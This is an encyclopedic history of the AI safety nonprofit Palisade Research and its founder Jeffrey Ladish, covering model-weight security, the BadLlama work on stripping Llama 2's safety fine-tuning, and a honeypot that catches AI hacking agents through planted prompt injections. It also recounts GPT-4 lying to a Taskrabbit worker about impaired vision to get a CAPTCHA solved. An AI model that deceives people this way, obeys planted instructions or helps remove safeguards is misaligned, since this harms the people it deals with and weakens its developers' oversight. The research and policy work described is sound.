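# Palisade Research: its founding by Jeffrey Ladish and its early history

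## Jeffrey Ladish's security work before Palisade

Palisade Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how well AI systems can hack and whether people can control the most advanced ones. Jeffrey Ladish, a computer security specialist, founded it in 2023 and is its executive director. He previously worked on security at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

Ladish's background is in information security, which protects computer systems and their data from theft, tampering and spying. He described his first job as a security engineer in a 2024 podcast interview, Filan's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*. He ran commercial scanners over thousands of machines on a company network, sorted the known flaws they found, and sent the worst to the engineers responsible for patching them. The biographical note in Ladish and Heim's *Information security considerations for AI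 and the long term future* (2022) lists a post at Concur Technologies, a business software firm, then the lead security job at Reserve, a cryptocurrency company, then his own consultancy. The consultancy was called Gordian. According to Ladish's *About* page, he has helped set up secure systems for dozens of technology companies, philanthropic organisations and projects on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster).

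Alongside this, Ladish spent a couple of years working on catastrophic risks from nuclear weapons and biotechnology. He shared some of his conclusions in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. After a couple of months' research, he concluded that several scenarios, each with more than a 1% chance over the next century, could cause civilisation to collapse, but that most such collapses would be temporary. He then dropped the subject because he thought only states could do much about recovery and he lacked the skills and resources for such a large project. He also argued that nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone, but added that this was no reason to stop worrying about it.

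Ladish told Filan that he had spent "a year or two" on biosecurity policy at Stanford with Megan Palmer. He gave neither dates nor a job title, but the work belongs somewhere in this period. In one forum comment, he suggested that someone with security skills should protect DNA synthesis machines from hackers who might use them to make a dangerous organism.

### His role at Anthropic

According to the available sources, Ladish helped build Anthropic's information security programme through the consultancy Gordian, as one of two part-time members of the security team. On his website, Ladish claims only to have helped "build out" the programme through Gordian. Palisade's staff page uses the same verb but omits Gordian, while SCAI's *Jeffrey LADISH* (2025), a biography for a Singapore conference, mentions it. In the 2022 post, written while he was at Anthropic, he said simply that he worked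 on the security team, as does InfoconDB's *Jeffrey Ladish*, an undated speaker biography. These accounts are consistent, since a consultant can work on a client's team.

In a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Ladish said that he and Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, had been the team's only members at the time of the 2022 post, both part-time. He put some of his effort into recruiting more people into AI security. "It was a very nervous place to be emotionally," he said.

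Ladish was on the team by 2 May 2022, when the post appeared, and left in 2022, according to a note he attached to the talk. None of the biographies says when he started, but Anthropic was founded in 2021, so he must have stayed less than two years. They also don't say what he did between leaving and founding Palisade. Jason Clinton, who had led security work on Google's Chrome infrastructure, joined Anthropic as chief information security officer in 2023 (IT Revolution, *Jason Clinton*). By February 2024, the team had a few dozen people by Ladish's count, so most of the programme in its later form must be other people's work.

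Ladish kept thinking about how hard it had been to measure security in that job. An engineer who keeps a service running can check how often it goes down, but Ladish could not tell whether the protections he put in place worked, because a capable intruder leaves no sign. He said the whole industry had this problem, pointing out that when the US National Security Agency's secret target lists leaked, most of the targets had never appeared in any public report of a breach.

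### Model weights, and what their holder can do with them

One thing an AI company has to guard is the very large file containing its model's weights. A language model is in effect an enormous formula, and the weights are the numbers in it. One of the smaller versions of LLaMA, Meta's family of models, has thirteen billion. Developers use expensive chips to adjust the weights until the formula is good at predicting the next word in a vast body of text. What the model has learned is in the weights, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power to run it has the model.

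Model weights are unusual among stolen secrets because a thief can use the model as soon as it is loaded. In the interview with Filan, Ladish contrasted them with the plans of the F-35 fighter, which Chinese hackers took from American contractors. The plans were useful, but nobody could build the aircraft from them alone, because so much of the necessary knowledge is in the builders' heads and factories.

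Many companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them monitor what customers ask, block some requests and close accounts. A developer that releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, gives up this control and cannot recall the copies. Developers can also lose this control by accident. Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA only to researchers who asked for them, but within a couple of weeks somebody had put them on a file-sharing network.

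After its initial training, a model will continue almost any text, including instructions for making a poison. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and refusals. The part of this training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests is called safety fine-tuning. It adjusts the same weights as the initial training, and anyone who has those weights can reverse the adjustments by training the model again on examples of it complying with harmful requests.

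Ladish thought safety fine-tuning was easy to undo because it leaves the model's knowledge intact and teaches it only to withhold that knowledge, so a modest number of counter-examples brings the old behaviour back. He admitted that he had no good account of the mechanism. Filan found this puzzling, because if refusal is so thin a layer, a few examples should also be enough to add it. Ladish guessed that the layer is thin but has to cover a very wide range of inputs. A model that has learned to refuse in English, for example, may still answer the same question in Swahili. The guess is plausible, but neither man treated it as settled. The practical claim that safety fine-tuning is easy to undo doesn't depend on it, and Palisade's first project tested that claim on a real model.

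### The argument of May 2022

Ladish and Lennart Heim published their post on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 May 2022. Heim worked on AI hardware and policy at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and had some background in security but had never worked in it full-time. Neither wrote on behalf of his employer. They addressed readers who already worried about AI, hoping more of them would take up security.

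The argument starts from a premise those readers would have accepted, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be an existential threat. AGI means a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. According to the post, experts disagree about how to build it safely but tend to agree that whoever builds it should be extremely cautious. A reader who rejects the premise can still find good reasons in the post for a company to guard its property, but no longer has the post's reason to treat security as urgent for everyone else.

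The post next discusses competition. States want AI for weapons and hacking, and AI companies, which had raised $216.6 billion in investment according to the post, hold intellectual property worth stealing for commercial reasons alone. The most worrying possibility in the post is that governments might come to see AGI as strategically decisive, as they once saw the atomic bomb, and fear that a rival would get there first. The post adds that this depends on what states believe, and that spying is a smaller concern if they fail to see the importance of AGI.

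The post then argues that defending against attackers of that class is very hard. Thirty-one people signed the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and each developer on such a project has a laptop and some access to the model. The core of the Linux operating system alone has more than 20 million lines of code, any of which may contain a flaw. People are an even weaker point, since an attacker can trick a help desk into resetting a password. The most elaborate attack among the post's examples, which the Israeli firm NSO Group built and sold to governments, took over an iPhone without its owner touching anything. Cruder examples include the hijacking of celebrity Twitter accounts in 2020 and the 2022 break-in at the chipmaker Nvidia, both possibly the work of teenagers. None of these attacks stole an AI model, but they support the claim that well-funded organisations lose secrets,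 and it is reasonable to infer that AI companies could too.

Ladish and Heim give two reasons for this conclusion but argue little for either. Better security would make it harder for careless or uncooperative groups to get AGI by stealing it, and it would ease the competitive pressure on groups that are trying to be careful. Ladish expanded on the first reason in the 2024 talk, saying that plans for handling a dangerous model depend on the caution of whoever is running it, and that someone willing to steal a model under pressure is unlikely to be that cautious. In the interview, he also said that a thief who is behind in a race has every reason to remove safeguards that make the model slower or less capable.

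The second route is weaker. A developer that trusts its security may feel able to spend longer on testing, but only if it feared theft. A rival can also catch up through its own research, which creates the same pressure and which security can't prevent.

The post also argues that work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, needs more of the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail. As an example of failing to apply this mindset, it describes researchers who have a tool that shows when a model is saying something it internally represents as false, and who train the model until the tool stops flagging its statements. The post does not explain why this is a failure, but the model may have learned to evade the tool.

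The recommendations were modest by comparison:

- Companies working towards AGI should build secure systems early, because security is hard to add later. Their suppliers, and researchers who hold strategic information about AI, should do the same.
- The first steps are ordinary ones: current devices and software, end-to-end encryption and strong multi-factor authentication.
- Since people are usually the weak point, staff need training and background checks.

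Ladish and Heim cared more about awareness of the threat and funding for infrastructure than about any particular measure. They also promised a follow-up post on how to move into a security career.

### Objections

The strongest criticism came from a reader who agreed that state hackers are extremely hard to stop but doubted that it mattered much, arguing that only a small proportion of the research that makes AI more capable travels between researchers through espionage. The reader conceded that misaligned AIs should obviously not leak. The comment has no reply from either author.

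The objection was probably right about 2022. Laboratories published much of what they found, and researchers took their knowledge with them when they changed employers, so stopping every spy would have slowed the spread of ideas very little. But nobody could measure how much of that spread came from spying, because successful spying mostly stays hidden, a problem that had bothered Ladish at Anthropic. In 2024 he said he expected that states had already stolen model weights or other crucial secrets from AI companies, but he offered no evidence.

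Even with this concession, the argument holds for finished models. Published papers spread ideas, but not the weights of a model that its developer has decided to keep. Those weights get out mainly through theft and leaks, even if espionage plays only a small part in how research spreads generally. The argument gets stronger as models become more dangerous and companies publish less. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, a later essay that is more alarmed in tone, has the same emphasis, arguing that the loss of GPT-4 would hardly matter but the loss of an AGI would.

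Part of the objection still stands. Ladish himself told Filan that a thief with GPT-4's weights would struggle to train its successor, which also takes engineers and source code. He had come to think that source code was probably more important to protect than weights, since it would let a reckless group build something stronger than what it stole. Source code is also harder to protect, because the file is far smaller and far more employees need to open it, so security is least likely to prevent source code theft, the kind that best fits the 2022 argument.

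Another commenter, who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, agreed with the aim but had little hope of achieving it. The commenter argued that real protection against a hostile state would require hardware and software designed in-house and a rule that no one person could change anything alone. These measures take money and time, so careful developers would fall behind careless ones. Some of this has since become practice. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* reports that the company is introducing controls that require two people's agreement. But the complaint about cost is serious, because the post's own reasoning about competition suggests that developers would be reluctant to adopt its remedy.

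Secrecy also has drawbacks. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which draws on the history of the atomic bomb, warns that secrecy can make AI systems more opaque, and that measures against spies may drive scientists out of the more conscientious projects. Another reader of the post observed that spying sometimes makes a race less intense, because a developer who learns that its rivals are far behind is less tempted to cut corners.

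By 2024 Ladish had largely conceded the point about cost. He guessed that full protection against the most capable states might take a third of an AI company's budget. He also cited an estimate from RAND, the American research institute, that the necessary research could take up to five years. A company that spent this much alone would be at a disadvantage to companies that did not, so he no longer expected them to achieve this protection by themselves. He wanted governments to step in, but said he had no clear plan for how.

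## The founding in 2023 and the first demonstration

Ladish was already running an organisation meant to inform governments when he told Filan in 2024 that he wanted them to step in. He said AI researchers took for granted some basic facts about their systems that most policymakers had never heard. He had expected this, but it still surprised him when he began showing people examples. He said he tended to assume, at gut level, that everyone knew what all his friends knew.

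He also thought abstract argument was a poor way to close the gap, because people who hear about AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) often can't tell what the discussion is about. Someone who has watched a particular system deceive a person, and has seen where it failed, can ask what would happen if it became ten times better. Ladish therefore wanted Palisade to show both what AI systems could do and what they couldn't, and to run the same tests on older and newer models so that people could see how fast the systems were improving.

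Filan asked whether this would teach anyone more than regular use of ChatGPT. "At some level, no," Ladish replied, and said he urged people to use chatbots for that purpose. But he said a model connected to other tools can do things that users would never see in a chat window. He also expected tasks that needed a lot of special engineering with one generation of models to need very little with the next, so a laborious demonstration might show early what ordinary users would soon have.

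### Registration and first funding

Palisade Research was founded in 2023, but the month is not documented. Impala's *Palisade Research*, a page on a website that compiles data on American charities, gives that year and an address in Dover, Delaware. Many American organisations register in Delaware and work elsewhere, and an early Palisade job advertisement lists its office in Berkeley. Palisade is a 501(c)(3), the American legal category for charities, and Granted AI's *Palisade Research Inc* dates the tax authority's ruling on its status to 2024.

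The advertisement lists three staff: Ladish as executive director, Charlie Rogers-Smith as chief of staff, and Kyle Scott, who handled the accounts and operations part-time. It mentions the UK AI Safety Institute, which the British government launched in November 2023, so the advertisement can't have been written much before then. Palisade wanted to hire two research engineers at $150,000 to $250,000 a year each, and promised them substantial influence over its strategy.

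Lucidodata's *Palisade Research*, which draws on the organisation's tax filing for 2023, shows revenue of about $669,000 and assets of $584,000. It lists three unpaid officers (a president, a secretary-treasurer and a board member) without naming them. It also gives total expenses as zero, which must be a gap in the data, because a new organisation that took in $669,000 and ended the year with $584,000 had to have spent at least about $85,000.

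According to the mission statement on the same page, Palisade worked on cybersecurity, deception and persuasion to understand how such abilities affect the risk of AI systems permanently disempowering humanity. Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, was therefore one of Palisade's stated concerns from early on, although its first project dealt with people misusing AI.

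Most of the money came from one donor, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme in which a panel of recommenders estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. Software turns the estimates into proposed grants, which the funders can then adjust. In its list for the second half of the year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) shows two sums from Tallinn to Palisade, both for general support:

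- $164,000 through SFF itself
- $401,627 through Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme with its own recommenders, which paid in two instalments, the first of $195,500

The round totalled $565,627. Some sources give about $370,000, which probably leaves out the first Lightspeed instalment, since the other two payments add up to $370,127. Lightspeed decided its grants first, and SFF took them into account to avoid giving any applicant too much.

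If Palisade recorded all of this as income in 2023, Tallinn supplied about 85% of its first year's revenue. The balance sheet is consistent with this. According to Impala, Palisade ended the year with $200,759 in cash and was owed $375,000, which is close to the sum of the two later payments. The cash would not have covered two engineers' salaries for a year, even at the bottom of the advertised range.

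### BadLlama

Palisade's first project began in the summer 2023 session of MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs junior AI safety researchers with senior mentors. Ladish was a mentor, and his fellows included Simon Lermen and Pranav Gade. They started with Alpaca, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model that a Stanford team had trained to follow instructions and to refuse some harmful ones. They wanted to know whether someone could cheaply remove the refusals and keep the rest of the model's behaviour. Ladish told Filan that most people would have guessed yes, but he thought nobody had tested it.

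A few weeks later Meta released Llama 2, and the group switched to it. This made the test more convincing, because critics could have dismissed a failure of Alpaca's refusals as a weakness of a small university project. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had promised to make safety a priority in Llama 2, and Ladish thought Meta's team had put a huge effort into the safety fine-tuning and done it fairly well.

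In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported that they could undo the model's safety fine-tuning for less than $200. Gade led a companion paper with the same three co-authors on a smaller version of Llama 2. The group called its altered models BadLlama and argued that, before releasing a model's weights, developers should consider what others could turn the model into.

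The researchers published few details because they did not want to make it easy for others to remove safeguards. By 2024 Ladish had stopped worrying about this, since other groups had published methods. Filan had noticed at least three papers in October 2023 doing "basically the same thing".

BadLlama confirmed something specialists already believed. Palisade Research described the work in its advertisement as "validating a well-known argument". Ladish had wanted to check the claim himself, but mainly he wanted to be able to make the point clearly in public.

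He also took the result as a reason to doubt that training so easy to undo would be enough to align an AGI. BadLlama is weak evidence for that, because it involved people deliberately altering a model, whereas much of the worry about AGI is about how a system behaves when nobody has tampered with it.

### Reception in the Senate

In June 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak of the first LLaMA model's weights and asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing it (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Palisade did not yet have a demonstration to show senators.

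The confrontation that made BadLlama known in Washington took place on 13 September 2023 (*Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, 2023) at the first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting between senators and more than twenty technology executives and advocates. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, hosted the forum with three colleagues. One of the speakers was Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful uses of technology.

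According to a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald, Harris told the room that his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to strip the safety controls from Llama 2, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Two people familiar with the meeting said Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet. In a statement, Harris accused Meta of having "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe'". In his prepared remarks, Zuckerberg defended open release, saying it gives more people and businesses access to the technology.

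Harris spoke of "his team", and the report does not mention Palisade, so it does not establish whether this was Palisade's work. Ladish told Filan that Harris had raised the BadLlama work with Zuckerberg, and Palisade made the same claim in its advertisement. Their account is plausible, although $800 is at least four times the cost in the later paper. Harris may have been describing an earlier, more expensive attempt, but no published explanation accounts for the difference.

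Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, lists among its press appearances an early 2024 Vox article about open-source AI "with Jeffrey Ladish", the same wording it uses for Harris's own appearances. This suggests that Ladish and the organisation were working together by then, which would make the phrase "his team" less surprising. It does not show that Ladish held a position there, or that they were already working together in September 2023. The Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), the notes to a podcast episode in which Harris discusses criticising Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg, does not mention Ladish.

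Senators at the forum heard the claim weeks before Lermen and colleagues published the paper behind it in October, so outside researchers could not yet examine the work. The senators heard a single alarming anecdote, whereas the paper measured how often the altered models still refused harmful requests.

Six days after the forum, Senator Maggie Hassan chaired a hearing on threats to national security from new technology. In the transcript, U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), she repeats the story of the $800 and the biological weapon and credits it to "an AI researcher" at the forum. Palisade counts this as a citation of BadLlama, but Hassan was passing on Harris's account and did not name Palisade or Ladish in her question.

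She also called it a "jailbreak", which usually means a prompt that tricks a model into answering. Harris had described a change to the model itself, which Meta had no way to block. The slip supports Ladish's view of what policymakers knew, as does Senator Mitt Romney's remark at the same hearing that he understood about half of the witnesses' recommendations, and that even this might be an overstatement.

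Palisade Research also said that it had used BadLlama to advise the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Palisade is the only source for this claim, and the advertisement gives no details of the advice. Ladish told Filan that friends had shown the work to people in Congress and the White House. He said some congressional staff already understood the point and could use the example to explain it to others. These accounts are good evidence that BadLlama got attention, but it is unknown whether it changed any decision.

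### The marginal-risk objection

Zuckerberg's retort summarized a serious objection to alarming demonstrations. Critics argue that what matters is marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do. If a search engine gives the same answer, the model adds almost no risk. Filan said he had some sympathy with this complaint about research that catalogues the nasty things language models will help with.

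Ladish accepted that open-weight models should be judged by their marginal risk, and he praised a Stanford policy paper that called for this. He said that if something takes five seconds to find on Google and two seconds to get from Llama, the difference is unimportant.

Experts disagreed about how large that risk was for biological weapons. At Hassan's hearing, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the information barrier was "already extremely low" and that other measures, such as screening DNA sequences, probably deserved higher priority. Jeff Alstott of RAND, who was more worried, told the U.S. Senate subcommittee that existing AI could already assist such attacks. He said information had been the last barrier to them, because a pandemic weapon needs no rare material like the fuel of a nuclear bomb. RAND was running the most relevant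 experiment, which compared teams with and without AI, but had not finished it when Harris and Zuckerberg argued.

BadLlama could not supply one. It showed that an altered model would answer, but not that the answer would help anyone. Ladish himself said that the model would respond to any question but was "just not that smart". Instructions can sound frightening and still be wrong or incomplete, and the published accounts of Harris's remarks don't mention any expert check of what Llama 2 had written. Harris had illustrated the project with the kind of claim it was least able to support, and Zuckerberg's answer was reasonable for Llama 2.

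Ladish replied to Zuckerberg, "Yep, that's true, but can we talk about future systems?" The reasoning behind this was roughly that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safety fine-tuning, and that as models became more capable, an open-weight model would eventually help people do serious harm that they could not do with a search engine. Its developer would then be unable to recall the copies, so someone had to decide on a limit before that point.

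BadLlama supports the first step, at least for models built like those of 2023. A developer might avoid the problem by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that removing its refusals would not expose any. Ladish knew of some methods that addressed safety during initial training, but said that nearly all safety training at the time could easily be removed.

The step about future harm is a forecast, and Ladish was more confident of it for hacking than for biology. He expected AI to become useful to hackers because hacking depends almost entirely on knowledge, experiments are cheap, and criminals already make money from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He thought the main thing preventing bioterrorism was that very few capable people want to kill large numbers of others. Even so, he thought it might matter a great deal if AI made ten times as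 many people capable of it.

The reply also needs a limit, since an appeal to future systems could otherwise justify restricting any model. Ladish did not claim to know where the limit should be. He wanted governments to bring leading experts together to debate the question, including people he disagreed with, such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The clearest example he gave Filan of having gone too far was an extreme case in which AI systems could build a successor more than twice as good without human help.

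His one criticism of the Stanford paper was that it ignored AGI and so left out "the most important part". He added that people who shared his concerns often left AGI out too, because misuse is easier to explain. In the Senate, too, a story about a biological weapon had stood in for a concern about much more powerful systems.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a later essay, treats it as obvious that anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it to hack, but notes that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on open weights. Ladish planned to test the objection by having Palisade set hacking challenges for people working without AI, people working with it, and AI systems working alone, and then measure how much the AI added.

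## Staff, money and projects in 2024

Palisade's post seeking two research engineers is undated, but hnhiring (2023), a site that collects job notices, lists a shortened version under November 2023. Palisade was therefore recruiting within weeks of publishing the BadLlama papers. Its only staff were Ladish, Rogers-Smith and Scott.

The engineers were to work on automated hacking, spear phishing and deception, and disinformation at scale. Palisade had already got GPT-4 to take control of computers running Windows 7 by using known flaws. These were easy targets because Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows 7 in 2020 and the machines lacked security updates. Palisade had also shown policymakers how to combine text, voice and image generators into a smear campaign against a journalist. Its dated publications include no report on either project, so it is unknown how reliably they worked.

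Ladish told Filan that by the spring of 2024 Palisade was concentrating on spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages written for a particular recipient, and on other ways of manipulating people into giving away information or access. He hypothesized that a well-prompted model could write a single phishing email about as well as a reasonably competent person, and Palisade was still testing this. He was more interested in whether a model could keep up a conversation long enough to win somebody's trust.

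### Arrivals and a departure

The most important recruit was Dmitrii Volkov, who came to lead research. According to Palisade Research, he dropped out of a doctorate at Purdue University to join. He was studying cybersecurity and formal methods, the use of mathematics to prove that software does what it should. He had earlier worked on compilers with JetBrains and on operating systems with the security firm Kaspersky. The staff page doesn't give the date he joined, but he co-wrote a Palisade paper published in October 2024. He was probably there by July, when Palisade published the third BadLlama, since his staff biography says he is proud of his "flock of badllamas".

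A researcher who publishes as Reworr, and who is also on the staff page, co-wrote the October paper. Ben Weinstein-Raun, a software engineer who had worked at two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was involved by the autumn. It is unclear who, if anyone, got the two jobs in the 2023 post. The staff page lists only one research engineer, Jeremy Schlatter, formerly of Google, OpenAI and MIRI, and doesn't show when he started.

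Rogers-Smith was still the contact for job applicants in autumn 2024. The later staff page omits Rogers-Smith and lists John Steidley as chief of staff, so Rogers-Smith left after that autumn, though the exact date and reason are unknown. Scott stayed on as treasurer and, according to Impala, sat on the board with Ladish and a third member, listed as Blake Borgenson.

### Balloons and greeting cards

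Early in 2024, one of Ladish's MATS fellows built a system that let a language model hire people through Taskrabbit, a website for odd jobs. The system hired one worker to fill balloons and bring them to an address, and another to buy and deliver greeting cards that said "congratulations". Ladish told Filan that it worked, and called it the most basic version of the idea.

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act on a website. The fellow used Taxy AI, an open-source browser extension that lets GPT-4 click and fill in forms, and added a good deal of Taskrabbit-specific code to guide the model.

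The demonstration showed that a model of that generation, with this help, could get strangers to do physical work for money. Both errands were harmless, so it did not test whether a worker would become suspicious. Ladish did not tell Filan how many attempts had failed, how much the fellow had to intervene, or whether the workers knew that a model had hired them. He expected to write the project up soon, but Palisade's list of publications does not include a report on it.

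He wanted to move on to errands closer to dangerous ones. One plan was to have a model without safeguards break a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, and then have a more capable model hire people to do each piece. He thought that with six months and five engineers he could make a system that hired Taskrabbit workers to build a bomb, but that anyone who could hire five engineers could have them build a much better one. He said the project was unimportant if judged by how much risk it added, the standard critics had applied to BadLlama.

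Ladish wanted to do the project because he thought most people didn't know that AI systems could already hire and pay people, and that seeing it happen in the real world would correct them. He was also interested in how good models are at inventing plausible reasons for odd requests. He gave the example of a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which GPT-4 needed a Taskrabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was an AI, the model said it had impaired vision. Ladish pointed out that nobody had told it to lie, only to complete the task.

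His other reason was the pace of progress. Taxy AI works on most websites without anyone having to program each form by hand. Ladish suspected that it would do much worse with GPT-3.5, the previous model, which would be evidence that models were becoming more generally able as they grew. This is the best argument for the project, because even a specialist would have learned something new from the comparison. But the comparison required running the same errands with both models and counting the successes, and Ladish said only that Palisade should test his suspicion.

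### Ursula and FoxVox

Palisade released two more demonstrations of deception within a week in July 2024. The first, Ursula, automated the preparation for a voice scam. Given a person's name, it searched the web for recordings, extracted the voice and trained an imitation of it. In the announcement, Palisade cited a fraud in which a fake executive on video had cost a Hong Kong company $25 million, and argued that making many such fakes had until then taken a lot of labour. Ladish had told Filan that he hoped to show an AI system deceiving somebody in a live conversation, and Ursula supplied one of the parts needed for that. Palisade presented Ursula to policymakers and wealthy individuals.

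FoxVox followed on 11 July. This Chrome extension uses GPT-4 to rewrite whatever web page the user has open with a chosen slant. In Palisade's published example, it rewrites the New York Times home page for a Fox News viewer or for a reader of Vox, a left-leaning news site. Palisade built it to let people experience how any website could secretly push an agenda or flatter its readers' biases.

FoxVox makes the danger easy to grasp, but its users have asked for the slant and know it is there. It therefore can't show whether secret rewriting would change anyone's mind, and the announcement reports no test of that. Partisan newspapers have long given different readers different versions of the same events, but AI can do this instantly for each reader, on any page. Few people tried FoxVox. Its Chrome Web Store page shows 110 users and describes it as something "to have fun with your friends".

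Two of the year's technical papers dealt with tampered models. The first, in June, described a new kind of backdoor (a harmful behaviour hidden in a model) that testers cannot trigger before the model is in use. The second, in December, extended the BadLlama result to GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI kept secret. Palisade removed GPT-4o's safeguards by training it further, without making it less capable, and noted that the method had been known for a year. Secret weights are therefore not enough to protect a model's safeguards if the company lets customers train it further.

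### The honeypot

Palisade also tried to find out whether criminals were actually using AI agents, which policymakers could not learn from these projects. It used a honeypot, a decoy computer that looks easy to break into and records whoever tries. Reworr had described the idea in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a four-week project for a course on AI alignment in June 2024. The project was runner-up for a technical research prize. Palisade announced a working version of the honeypot on 17 October.

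Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe how it works in a paper whose title begins with the same name. They put decoys at ten internet addresses in various countries, gave some of the decoys names that suggested government secrets, and made sure search engines popular with hackers would find them. The hard part was telling apart AI agents, human hackers, and the ordinary automated programs that attack every server on the internet.

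They did this by planting messages addressed to a language model in the text that a visitor sees on connecting, in the server's answers to common commands, and in some of its files. This technique, known as prompt injection, is meant to make a model follow instructions its user never gave. One planted message described a secret command that had to include the name of the first American president. An ordinary attack program could not interpret the message. A human might follow it, but would need several seconds to read it and type a reply. In the researchers' own tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically responded within 1.7 seconds.

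The researchers therefore classed a visitor that followed the planted instructions as a potential AI agent, and one that also did so quickly as a confirmed agent. Speed alone could not identify an agent, because most ordinary attack programs were just as fast. The researchers also found that a message presented as important and coming from the agent's own user worked better than a bare order to ignore previous instructions.

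Palisade Research's October announcement, *LLM Honeypot*, reported over 1.7 million interactions with the honeypot. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, written after three months of operation, reported 7,584,034, and the paper, as revised in January 2025, reported 8,130,731. Among the interactions counted in the paper, Reworr and Volkov found eight potential AI agents, or about one per million attempts. The project's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, later showed 16,629,593 interactions.

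Even the count of eight may be too high. One visitor followed the planted instructions with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, as expected of an agent. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers thought it was probably a person who had followed the instructions.

The honeypot will also have missed some attacks involving AI, because it could not recognise an agent that ignored the planted text, or hackers who consulted a chatbot but typed the commands themselves. Reworr and Volkov acknowledge that the decoys received only a small part of the internet's traffic, and that attackers may use more sophisticated methods against better-protected targets.

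*Hunting for AI Hackers* compares the result with the standard curve for the spread of a new technology, in which the first 2.5% of users are the "innovators", and places AI hacking in that group. The comparison is loose because the curve counts users, whereas the honeypot counts attempts, and a single attack program can make thousands of them. So AI agents could have been a much larger share of attackers than one in a million, although eight in three months is still very few.

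In Bloomberg Tax's *Turbocharged Cyberattacks Are Coming Under Empowered AI Agents*, Volkov and Ladish describe the honeypot as an early warning. With detections near zero, any later rise should stand out. But the count depends on agents falling for the planted messages. If developers train their models to resist such tricks, detections could fall while attacks increase.

### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

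Also in October, Palisade commented on a proposed US rule on AI reporting. On 11 September the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, had proposed that developers of the largest AI models report to it every quarter. The proposal came out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the rule would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to very large computing clusters, and reports would cover companies' plans for the following six months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) asked for comments by 11 October, the date Palisade gives for its comment.

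Palisade Research supported the rule and proposed five additions:

- a protected and preferably anonymous channel through which employees could tell the bureau about misleading reports or about dangers
- quarterly interviews with employees, chosen by the bureau from several teams
- companies' forecasts of when they or others would build models with certain dangerous abilities
- a short summary form that a non-expert could understand
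- notice within five days of any sudden advance that posed an imminent security risk

The proposals about employees address an obvious weakness in the rule, that each company would write its own report. The summary form fits Ladish's view that officials lacked basic facts about AI. The forecasts would have been harder to use, since a company could be badly wrong or deliberately vague without breaking any rule. The forecasts would have covered abilities that the executive order had already named, including the use of deception to escape human control, so Washington had by then recognised loss of control as a subject, at least formally.

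LawAI thought the rule was unlikely to face a challenge in court and would probably last unless the next administration dropped it. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule, and Palisade's additions went no further.

### Income and spending

Palisade's revenue grew almost fivefold in 2024, to about $3.2 million, and Palisade spent about $1.5 million. Its net assets rose from $549,124 to $2,272,551 over the year, according to Impala. It ended 2024 with $1.9 million in cash, enough for more than a year at the same rate of spending.

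The largest grant came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Both funders list the grant as $1,680,000, and Good Ventures records it as general support awarded in June 2024. Both also note that the amount changed in August, which may partly explain why secondary sources disagree about the grant's date and size. Good Ventures reports a separate grant of $1,843,463 in May 2025.

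Jaan Tallinn, who had supplied most of Palisade's money in 2023, gave again. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $586,000 for general support, including $230,000 that Palisade had already received as a "speculation grant", an advance paid before the panel finishes its work. The main panel recommended the entire sum, while two smaller panels focused on fairness and freedom recommended nothing.

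The rest of the money is harder to trace. Grantable's *Palisade Research*, a profile based on funders' tax filings, lists seven other sources that together gave about $1.66 million in 2024. The largest were Founders Pledge, which gave $726,000, and the Good Forever Foundation, which gave $300,000. With Open Philanthropy's grant, the total is more than $3.3 million, which exceeds Palisade's revenue for the year even without counting anything from Tallinn.

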